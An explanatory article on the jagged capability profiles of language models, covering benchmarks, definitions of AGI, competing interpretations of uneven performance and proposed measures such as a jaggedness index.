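# Jagged capability profiles of language models as evidence on the distance to general intelligence

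## What a jagged capability profile is

A jagged capability profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have such profiles, beating experts at some tasks and failing at others that most people find easy. Researchers disagree about what this implies for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly defined as AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks).

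GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, has both the expert-level successes and the everyday failures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, as 97.6%. Astra also helped to find a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best known bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI is describing its own product here, but it released the proof along with the claim.

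Guo, Gu and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that the same model, Astra, correctly answered 53.6% of 522 questions about images and video clips, while a group of 20 people got 93.1% right. The questions include whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars and why a person in a clip stops running after a bus. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since moved ahead of Astra on Scale Labs' leaderboard for this test with 55.4%, but the lead is well inside the margin of error. OpenAI has also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (late November 2026) described it as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the same jagged pattern.

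### How developers train and test the models

Training starts with text prediction. The model goes through an enormous body of text, including encyclopedia articles, news stories and computer code, and predicts the next word at each point. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that a model can't do this seemingly narrow task well without acquiring considerable knowledge of the world.

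Developers then train the model on human feedback. People rate or rank the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. This training is most of what turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

More recently, developers have added verifiable-reward training, which is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. According to an Indian Express report on the unevenness of AI, the model works through thousands of problems, and the training strengthens the methods that led to right answers. This might produce a lopsided profile, because some skills are much easier to check than others. A program can run code and check whether it works, so models can easily get a lot of practice at coding. No such program exists for questions like why somebody stopped running after a bus.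 Guo and colleagues needed human writers and three rounds of review to get dependable answers to such questions, and they kept only 522 of the 3,466 questions written. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that this kind of training may make profiles more jagged because it pushes a model towards specific goals, but they ran no experiment to test this conjecture.

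A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In the parked-cars benchmark, the model writes a free answer, and a second model, Claude Opus 5, marks it against criteria that people wrote. The answer counts only if it meets every criterion. There are 723 criteria for the 522 questions, so most questions have one, and the strictness of this rule can't explain much of the gap. When Guo and colleagues ran Astra without the images and videos, its score fell to 6.6%, so the questions require looking at them.

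Scores also depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. When Guo and colleagues gave models tools for manipulating the images, the gap between the models and people narrowed but did not close.

The 93.1% is a human baseline, meaning the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks, used for comparison with the model's score. Here the group was 20 annotators who answered in the same free form as the models. A baseline depends heavily on who is in the group and which tasks are chosen. Guo and colleagues removed every question that required specialist knowledge and every question on which their reviewers did not all agree, so people were bound to do well on the rest. The 40-point gap is therefore good evidence that the best models get many questions wrong that people find easy, but it is not an estimate of how models compare with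 people at seeing in general.

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar points in the 1980s, and the idea is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract reasoning. Minsky added that the skills people use unconsciously are the hardest to reverse engineer. This lack of awareness would also explain why people underrate those skills.

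Astra's trouble with parked cars fits Moravec's description well, but many other failures of language models don't. Morris and colleagues cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Under Moravec's paradox, the weak spots should be in perception and mobility. Arithmetic involves neither, and people expected computers to do it well.

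The word "jagged" comes from a paper that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors posted in September 2023, on a field experiment with consultants who used AI at work. They described a "jagged technological frontier", an irregular border around the tasks that AI can do. Two tasks that seem equally difficult can lie on opposite sides of it. On this account, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it.

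Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. In a social media post, *Jagged Intelligence*, he listed errors that the best models of the time made. They gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped. Mollick replied to point out the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) concludes in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's phrase.

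The most important part of Karpathy's post contrasts models with people. He wrote that much human knowledge and problem-solving ability is "highly correlated" and improves "all together, from birth to adulthood". He gave no data for this claim, and taken literally it is too strong. Morris and colleagues point out that no single person is equally good at everything, so they compare models with groups of people and count a model as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the group's.

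Still, a weaker version of the remark is enough to make jaggedness interesting. If someone has proved a new theorem about primes, we can safely assume they know which of two decimals is bigger. Exams for people rely on this kind of inference, because the examiner tests a few abilities and infers the rest. The inference may fail for a language model, so a score that would be informative about a person's untested abilities could be nearly uninformative about the model's.

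### Two meanings of the word

People use "jagged" to describe two things that are easy to confuse. One is unevenness across domains, where a model is strong in one broad area and weak in another. The other is local inconsistency, where a model succeeds on one task and fails on another that looks almost the same to a person. Karpathy's post includes examples of both.

Morris and colleagues work through an example of unevenness across domains with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. They take the model's score on a test, subtract the human average, and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores:

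z = (model score − human average) / human standard deviation

The result is the number of standard deviations between the model's score and the average score in the comparison group. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the model scored 13.2. People average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model is 1.99 standard deviations above average, or in about the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 41%. People average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model is 1.02 standard deviations below average, or in about the bottom 16%.

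The comparison groups differ, though. Morris and colleagues treat the competition entrants as experts, and they do not treat the people who solved the puzzles that way. Against ordinary adults on both tests, the model would look more lopsided still. (The valley itself has since gone, at least for the leading models: OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.)

Measured this way, jaggedness doesn't depend on a system's overall level. A system that trails people by the same number of standard deviations on every test has a perfectly smooth profile, and so does one that leads them by the same number on every test. A model can also match people on average while scoring well above them on some tests and well below them on others.

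The cleanest example of local inconsistency is artificial. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small model that solves 99.9% of randomly scrambled 15 puzzles, the game with sliding numbered tiles, but fails on one that is a single move from finished. *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) uses "jagged" mainly in this sense, for excellent performance on certain problems and "surprising failures on other similar problems". The Indian Express reports an everyday case. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would be good advice for nearly any other errand at that distance. This is an anecdote about unnamed chatbots, and the question is something of a trick, but few people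 would fall for it.

A chart can show unevenness across domains, with one bar for mathematics, another for visual reasoning and so on. People are uneven in this way too; some fine mathematicians can't cook. Local inconsistency, where a model solves one problem but fails a similar one, makes the chart itself less reliable. A single bar for mathematics is useful only if a model that gets some problems right is likely to get similar ones right. Where that fails, the height of the bar depends on which problems the test happens to include.

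### Definitions of AGI

How much a weak area counts against a model depends on what one means by AGI, and Musser describes how the term's meaning has shifted. In the 1990s it was used by a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when that was unfashionable. Many people have since come to use it for intelligence above the human level, although breadth and level are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas is willing to call those early models AGI, as he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023. If breadth at any level is enough, a jagged profile is hardly an obstacle to calling a model AGI.

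Most definitions also set some level of performance, and they differ considerably in how they treat unevenness. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition requires only "most" such work, a system could fail at a large minority of paid work, and at every task nobody is paid to do, and still qualify. It's also unclear whether "most" is counted by tasks, hours or wages, and a very uneven system might pass on one count and fail on another.

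*Levels of AGI*, an earlier framework by Morris and others at Google DeepMind, grades systems instead of setting a single threshold. Morris and colleagues now base the grade on the capability floor, the level a system reaches on its weakest relevant abilities. "Emerging" is a low grade, and the next one up, "Competent", corresponds to the median skilled adult. Peaks above the floor don't raise the grade, but Morris and colleagues expect that a system with high enough peaks could transform parts of society well before its floor reaches the human level.

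Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AGI is AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. They score models on a list of broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence. Under this definition, a model that excels at mathematics but lacks an ability that every well-educated adult has is not AGI.

Astra scored 53.6% on questions about everyday scenes, and how much that matters depends on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's definition, it matters only to the extent that paid work depends on reading such scenes, which is a lot for a driver or a nurse and very little for a programmer. Under the *Levels* framework, it could limit the whole system's grade if this kind of visual inference counts as a relevant ability. By Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, it is a shortfall, because a well-educated adult has all the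 abilities the questions require. So people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether AGI is here. Some of this disagreement appeared at Astra's launch, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may one day look back on "about this time", and perhaps on this model, as when AGI was created. Greg Kamradt, who heads the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, praised the model's progress but wrote that his organisation was not claiming that it is AGI.

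But definitions don't settle what underlies the scores, and researchers disagree about it. Karpathy thought in 2024 that the weaknesses were not fundamental and called for more work, while Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI whom Mitchell quotes, says that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and calls this very fundamental. The question is what the unevenness of language models shows about how far they are from AGI. It may reflect a limited number of gaps in an ability that is already largely general, or a kind of competence that isn't general, in which case the high scores are misleading. A profile this uneven may also have no single distance from AGI to measure.

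## The competing readings and what each predicts

### The scattered-gaps reading

On the scattered-gaps reading, language models already have a largely general ability, with a limited number of separate deficits. Trouble with everyday scenes is then a real handicap, but no reason to doubt their abilities elsewhere.

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argues that the language models of the day were already general rather than narrow systems, even though they invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. A narrow system does only what its engineers had in mind. Deep Blue only played chess, and MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. In their view, even a system trained on many tasks is narrow if its engineers chose all the tasks beforehand. A language model can attempt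 a task that nobody planned for, because a user can describe it.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt, with no change to its weights. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of asking for "equiantonyms", which they define as opposites with the same number of letters. They also list the range of topics, tasks, media and languages that models can handle, but a sceptic could attribute most of that to broad training data, so their argument depends mostly on in-context learning.

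They compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable and had far more memory, but ENIAC already had the key property of generality. For computers, though, generality has an exact meaning. A universal Turing machine can do anything that any other Turing machine can do, given a description of that machine. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. Without a comparable definition for intelligence, nobody can check whether a language model is general in the way ENIAC was. Agüera y Arcas still maintained in a 2026 interview with Poggio Lab, a group at MIT, that language models are real intelligence and not an imitation of it.

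Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more recent case in a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They think current models meet the lower two tiers, and that the superhuman tier can't be a requirement because hardly any people meet it.

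They respond to jaggedness by arguing that people are uneven too. No individual can do every cognitive task, and we don't conclude that individuals lack general intelligence. Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". People also have false memories and cognitive biases, so making things up shouldn't disqualify models either. Duraisamy's *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (2026) puts the unevenness in the name, much as Mollick had with "Jagged AGI". His version requires expert-level competence across many tasks, and he judges it by what a system does, not by what it "is".

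This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection. It is a weaker answer to Karpathy, who argued that people's abilities go together, which can be true even if people have gaps. A Daily Nous reader made the related point that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers were likely to be weak, and that her actual errors would probably match. The reader also called a language model's errors "completely unpredictable", which is surely too strong, and offered no data. But the disagreement is about the pattern of the gaps, so showing that people have gaps doesn't settle it.

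David Duffy, another commenter there, thinks of language models as having something like neurological deficits. They don't remember previous conversations, for instance, which resembles Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. Patients can have very strange gaps in their abilities and still be generally intelligent. This comparison is better than the one with ordinary people whose abilities are uneven, because it answers the complaint that the failures of models look inhuman.

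The scattered-gaps reading depends on the list of deficits being limited. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at GPT-5's launch that AGI would come when AIs get continuous learning, a gap the essay's author had never heard him name before. One remark proves little, but if new deficits kept appearing as old ones were fixed, the list would be hard to call limited. New deficits would count even more strongly against the bolder claim that only a few identifiable bottlenecks remain, because that claim requires the list to be nearly complete already.

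Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also conceded that passing a law or medical exam shows less about a model than about a person, because developers often tune the training narrowly to the types of question on the exam. They wrote that models that pass these exams are not fully qualified lawyers or doctors.

### The different-competence reading

On the different-competence reading, that concession applies nearly everywhere, and good scores overstate how near AGI is because the competence behind them is not general.

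In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever about the mismatch between models' test scores and their economic impact. Sutskever described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points this out, it brings back the first. He found it hard to see how a system with such good scores could do this. One of his explanations was that developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning and tend to take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on. If models also generalize poorly, he said, they will score well on tests but improve much less elsewhere. At about the same time, The Information reported that a growing number of researchers doubted that reinforcement learning would lead to AGI.

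Sutskever illustrated the point with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career. Sutskever agreed and said that models are like the first, "but even more".

The story shows that the same score can mean different things depending on how it was achieved. But the student who practised too much still has ordinary general intelligence, so the analogy alone shows only that scores are inflated. To show that models lack something general, Sutskever turns to how people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 10 hours. Sutskever largely accepts that evolution could explain this by having prepared people for seeing and moving, but he thinks mathematics and coding are far too recent for the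 same explanation. He reasons that if people learn even these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better learning method than models, not just a better starting point. That is plausible, though mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity.

Sutskever also recalled reading about a man whose brain damage left him without emotions. The man stayed articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions give people a running sense of how well they are doing, and that current training makes little use of anything similar. If he's right, a single gap could cause failures almost everywhere and look from the outside like a different kind of competence, so the two readings overlap. The practical difference is whether developers can repair the failures one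 at a time or have to change how models learn.

Mitchell puts more weight on the possibility that models get right answers for the wrong reasons. Her example is a 2018 neural network that was highly accurate at classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of malignant lesions often included one. The network would have done worse on photographs without rulers, but its accuracy score didn't show this. The example shows that the problem can occur, but because the network was an image classifier, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in chatbots.

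Mitchell traces the failures to differences in development, since people have bodies and drives and learn by intervening in the world. She quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Taken literally, that claim no longer applies to the leading models, because developers also train them on images and by trial and error. The lack of a body might explain why Astra has trouble with parked cars, but a body would not have helped GPT-4o count the r's in "barrier".

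Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the *Nature* commentary in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible performance across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and his co-authors have weakened the term. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the commentary shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

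Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In 1964 two psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons could then do the same with new photographs. Few would conclude that pigeons can reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or mixed, though, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is good evidence that the models work differently from people, but not yet that they lack generality, because a different process could still be general, and overconfidence could be one more gap to close.

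The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the more basic objection at Daily Nous that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. A look-up table with a stored reply for every possible typed input could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, as Maudlin acknowledges, and no language model is one. But his more modest point still holds, that what we know about how a system produces its answers affects what we can conclude from them, just as an exam result means less if the candidate had the textbook open.

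Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer this sort of objection by refusing to require that an intelligent system work in any particular way. If a system can pass a test without being intelligent, they would improve the test with new questions that the system can't answer from memory of its training data. The two sides are closer than they sound, since critics also want tests with unfamiliar material.

They disagree more about learning. Chen and his co-authors accept that models need far more data than children do, but they don't think this matters, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a year. That is true of chess but less convincing about general intelligence, because the player who took a year will probably also learn the next game faster. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, bases his measure of intelligence on this kind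 of learning efficiency.

### What brain-like learning has that models lack

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might be used in AI, has a more specific account of what is missing. When developers finish training a language model, they freeze its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model can then take in new information only through its context window, the text it is currently processing. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) contrasts this with AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose weights kept changing as it played huge numbers of games against itself. AlphaZero went from random play to expert level with no expert games to copy, much as humanity invented mathematics and science with nobody to copy from.

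Byrnes doesn't think longer context windows or better note-taking can replace this. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert in some field, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

He also argues that a model can't pick up this kind of learning by imitation. Suppose developers train a model to predict the moves of a game-playing program as it improves over a million steps, and then freeze the model. The program improved by changing its weights, but the model's weights are now fixed, so to keep imitating the program it would have to run a second learning algorithm inside itself. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find that algorithm, but a real model will only find the closest approximation its design allows. So Byrnes expects a language model to be good at imitating Joe as he is today, or as he would be after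 a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not at imitating the learning in between.

These are thought experiments, not measurements, and some readers disagreed. One pointed to work from February 2026 by Sakana, an AI company, in which a second network almost instantly produces updates to a model's weights. Byrnes replied that this isn't what he means by real continual learning. Another suggested that a model could learn something in context and developers could then train it on the result. Byrnes answered that the learning would then come from the training loop, not from imitation. Developers could still add such a loop to a language model, and Byrnes says his post does not show that language models can't reach superintelligence. His argument also doesn't depend on jaggedness, because a model with a perfectly smooth profile and frozen weights would have the same limitation.

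### The no-single-distance reading

On the no-single-distance reading, an uneven profile makes "distance to AGI" ill-defined, so we should track abilities separately. Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio took this position in February 2026 when he launched the International AI Safety Report in India. He said the idea of AGI reaching human levels might have been exciting a few years ago but "now it is meaningless" (Das, *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*). He expects systems that are extremely weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands.

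Bengio's concern is practical. The safety report describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An attacker can use that ability even if the agent fails at everyday reasoning, such as working out why somebody stopped running after a bus. A government that waits for an "AGI moment" before it acts could therefore wait too long. Bengio's remark was conditional on AI staying jagged, so he would presumably change his mind if profiles became smooth.

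A single distance to AGI is hard to define because it depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose model A scores 95% on mathematics and 50% on everyday scenes, while model B scores 70% on both. With equal weights, A averages 72.5% and B averages 70%, so A seems closer to AGI. If everyday scenes count twice as much as mathematics, A averages 65% and B is ahead. If one model were better at everything, the weights would not affect the order.

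Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, reach a similar position from another direction. They want researchers to stop looking for a hidden quantity called intelligence and to measure how broadly and reliably a model performs. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q specifies how much each task counts. We can use the formula without assuming anything about what produces the scores, but we have to choose Q, and that choice caused the trouble with models A and B.

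An average can mislead, since one model might fail only easy tasks and another only hard ones, so Dhar and colleagues also plot success against difficulty. This requires ranking the tasks by difficulty first, which is a problem for jagged models. A proof about prime numbers is harder than a question about parked cars for nearly everyone, but apparently not for Astra.

The no-single-distance reading is compatible with either of the others, because it concerns whether one number can summarise a profile, not what produces the profile. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that general intelligence needs a "multidimensional scorecard". Someone who fixes a list of relevant abilities and grades a system by its capability floor will still get a definite distance, though other people may not accept the list.

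### What depends on the answer

If the scattered-gaps reading is right, today's models are most of the way to AGI, and developers mainly need to fix the remaining gaps. A rival trying to build AGI from algorithms derived from the brain would start far behind. If the different-competence reading is right, much of the current developers' lead may be of little use, because it is a lead in something other than general intelligence.

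In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from a very different approach, which he calls "brain-like AGI", rather than from larger language models. He thinks probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him.

Other positions fall in between. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who has modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thinks language models lack any counterpart to them and expects AGI to look like "extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Another reader suggested that developers could combine a brain-like algorithm with imitation of human data on the scale that language models use. In either case, much of the lead would carry over.

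Sutskever told Patel that researchers have proved important new ideas with little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, took two graphics processors. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind language models, took more than 64. So a newcomer with a better idea might be able to demonstrate it cheaply. Sutskever has an interest in this being true, since he runs a company with far less money than OpenAI. But he also agreed with Patel that the transformer only caught on as people validated it with increasing computing power, and he thinks more computing power helps to build the best system. A lead in data centres would therefore keep much of its value under a new approach, even if a lead in language models did not.

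The different-competence reading also doesn't imply that AGI is far off in time. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, asks how big a new paradigm AGI would need. He lists the landmarks on the way to current models as neural networks (1950s), multi-layer networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024). A missing idea about as big as step-by-step reasoning could arrive soon, while one as big as deep learning might take decades. Experts disagree about the timing even for a single gap. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel doubts that anyone will solve continual learning within the next few years, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has sounded more hopeful.

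### Why unevenness alone settles little

We should expect jagged profiles under both readings, so jaggedness itself isn't strong evidence for the different-competence reading. It favours that reading only to the extent that it is more likely under that reading than under the other.

Here is an invented example. Suppose someone gives the scattered-gaps and different-competence readings a probability of 50% each and ignores other possibilities. She thinks that a markedly jagged profile has a probability of 0.6 if the scattered-gaps reading is true and 0.8 if the different-competence reading is true. By Bayes' theorem, once she learns that the profile is jagged, her probability for the scattered-gaps reading is:

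(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

Suppose a nearly general model has a 60% chance of showing a jagged profile, and a model without general ability has an 80% chance. Seeing a jagged profile then lowers the probability that a model is nearly general only from 50% to 43%. The 60% is fairly high because developers give models the most practice at tasks that a program can check, which could make even a nearly general model jagged. The 80% is not higher because a model without general ability could still look smooth if developers had trained it about equally on everything people test.

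Choosing 0.3 and 0.9 instead would lower the probability of the scattered-gaps reading to 25%. But anyone defending such numbers has to explain why a nearly general system would be unlikely to have a jagged profile, and the jaggedness alone doesn't explain that.

Further examples of the same kind add less evidence than they seem to, because they aren't independent. Several may have the same cause, and anyone who already knows that models are jagged should expect more such failures on either reading. Treating ten embarrassing failures as independent, each with a likelihood of 0.6 on the scattered-gaps reading and 0.8 on the other, would lower the probability of the scattered-gaps reading from 50% to about 5%, which is too far.

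A result that is likely on one reading and unlikely on the other would change their probabilities much more. For example, if a result had a probability of 0.1 on the scattered-gaps reading and 0.7 on the different-competence reading, observing it would lower the probability of the scattered-gaps reading from 43% to about 10%.

### What the two readings predict

Neither camp has published a full list of predictions, but their accounts imply different results for six kinds of evidence. The predictions differ most between the pure versions of the two accounts. If models lack one part that affects nearly everything, as Sutskever's story about the man without emotions suggests, some results could fall between what the two accounts predict.

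| Kind of evidence | Scattered-gaps reading | Different-competence reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between tests | Models that do well on one test do well on most others, and a few tests stand apart | Scores go together mainly where tests resemble each other or developers trained for both |
| Altered wording | Small losses when the task stays the same for a person, except near a known gap | Large losses, even in areas where the model scores very well |
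| Unfamiliar tasks | Models learn new tasks from instructions and a few tries, unless the task needs a missing ability | Performance drops sharply as tasks move away from the training data |
| Internal mechanisms | The same mechanisms do the same job across many subjects | Many separate shortcuts, each tied to a narrow type of problem |
| Real work | Failures have a few recurring causes, such as poor memory or vision | Failures are varied and hard to predict, even on work that resembles the tests |
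| The way gaps close | One repair improves many tasks, including some that developers never targeted | Gaps close one at a time after targeted training, and similar tasks stay weak |

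## Capability profiles measured against people

A capability profile replaces one overall score with a score for each ability. Researchers have to decide which abilities to include, which people to compare the model with, and how to combine the results. These decisions can greatly change how close to AGI a model appears, even when its answers stay the same.

### Ten abilities from research on human intelligence

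*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results. Psychologists built the theory mainly through factor analysis. They gave many people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group suggested an underlying ability. The theory divides broad abilities, such as reasoning, into many narrow ones, such as working out a hidden rule from examples.

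Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and give each 10% of a total "AGI score". They leave out physical skills. A score of 100% means mastery of everything on the list, so the standard is a highly proficient person and not just anyone with a college degree. These are the points they gave two OpenAI models, with a maximum of 10 for each ability:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
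|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
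| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 falls 43 points short of the maximum. It lost 22 of those points on the three kinds of memory, 17 on vision, hearing and speed, four on knowledge and reasoning, and none on reading, writing and mathematics. The deficits are concentrated in a few areas, roughly as we would expect on the scattered-gaps reading, but totals like these can't reveal local inconsistency.

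The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. The tests include recalling the name of someone the model met yesterday, summarizing the end of a novel draft from the day before, and remembering a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deficit perhaps the most significant bottleneck and compare it to amnesia, because users have to explain the context again in every interaction.

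The scores are judgements, though. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that anyone can use to grade a system by hand, and accept that different graders could reach different totals. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its 57% describes an older generation of models.

### Do workarounds count?

Developers often use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. For example, they put an entire codebase into the context window because the model can't remember it from last week, or connect the model to a search engine because it sometimes invents facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A search engine can supply published facts, but it can't replace a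 memory of private conversations.

People also use notebooks and search engines, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people but suggest also measuring the whole system, including its tools. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. A separate program that tracks the surroundings can in effect supply this ability to a model that lacks it.

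Whether a workaround should count depends on the question being asked. An employer who wants a job done has no reason to care where the memory is stored, but it matters for judging whether a model can learn from experience, since notes can't replace learning if Byrnes is right. For AGI, the useful test is a task that takes a person weeks to learn. If a system with notes and search can do that task as well as the person, calling its memory a contortion is mostly an objection to its design.

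### An index of jaggedness

A model could score 57% with ten nearly equal scores or ten very unequal ones. Morris and colleagues therefore propose a separate index for the unevenness. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores, which measure its distance from the human average on each task:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the model's z-score on task i, and z̄ is the average of its z-scores. Morris and colleagues first limit every z-score to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman result can't outweigh the rest.

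A worked example compares two models on mathematics and visual reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro has z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning. Their average is 0.49, and each score lies about 1.5 from it, so J = 1.50. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, with an average of 1.38 and a J of 0.91. The newer model therefore scores higher on average and more evenly across the two tasks.

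Two tasks with different human groups can't support a general claim about either model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. If the models were compared with ordinary adults instead of competition entrants in mathematics, both would almost certainly reach the cap of 3. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models would look considerably more jagged than they do against competition entrants, though Gemini 3 Pro would still be the less jagged of the two.

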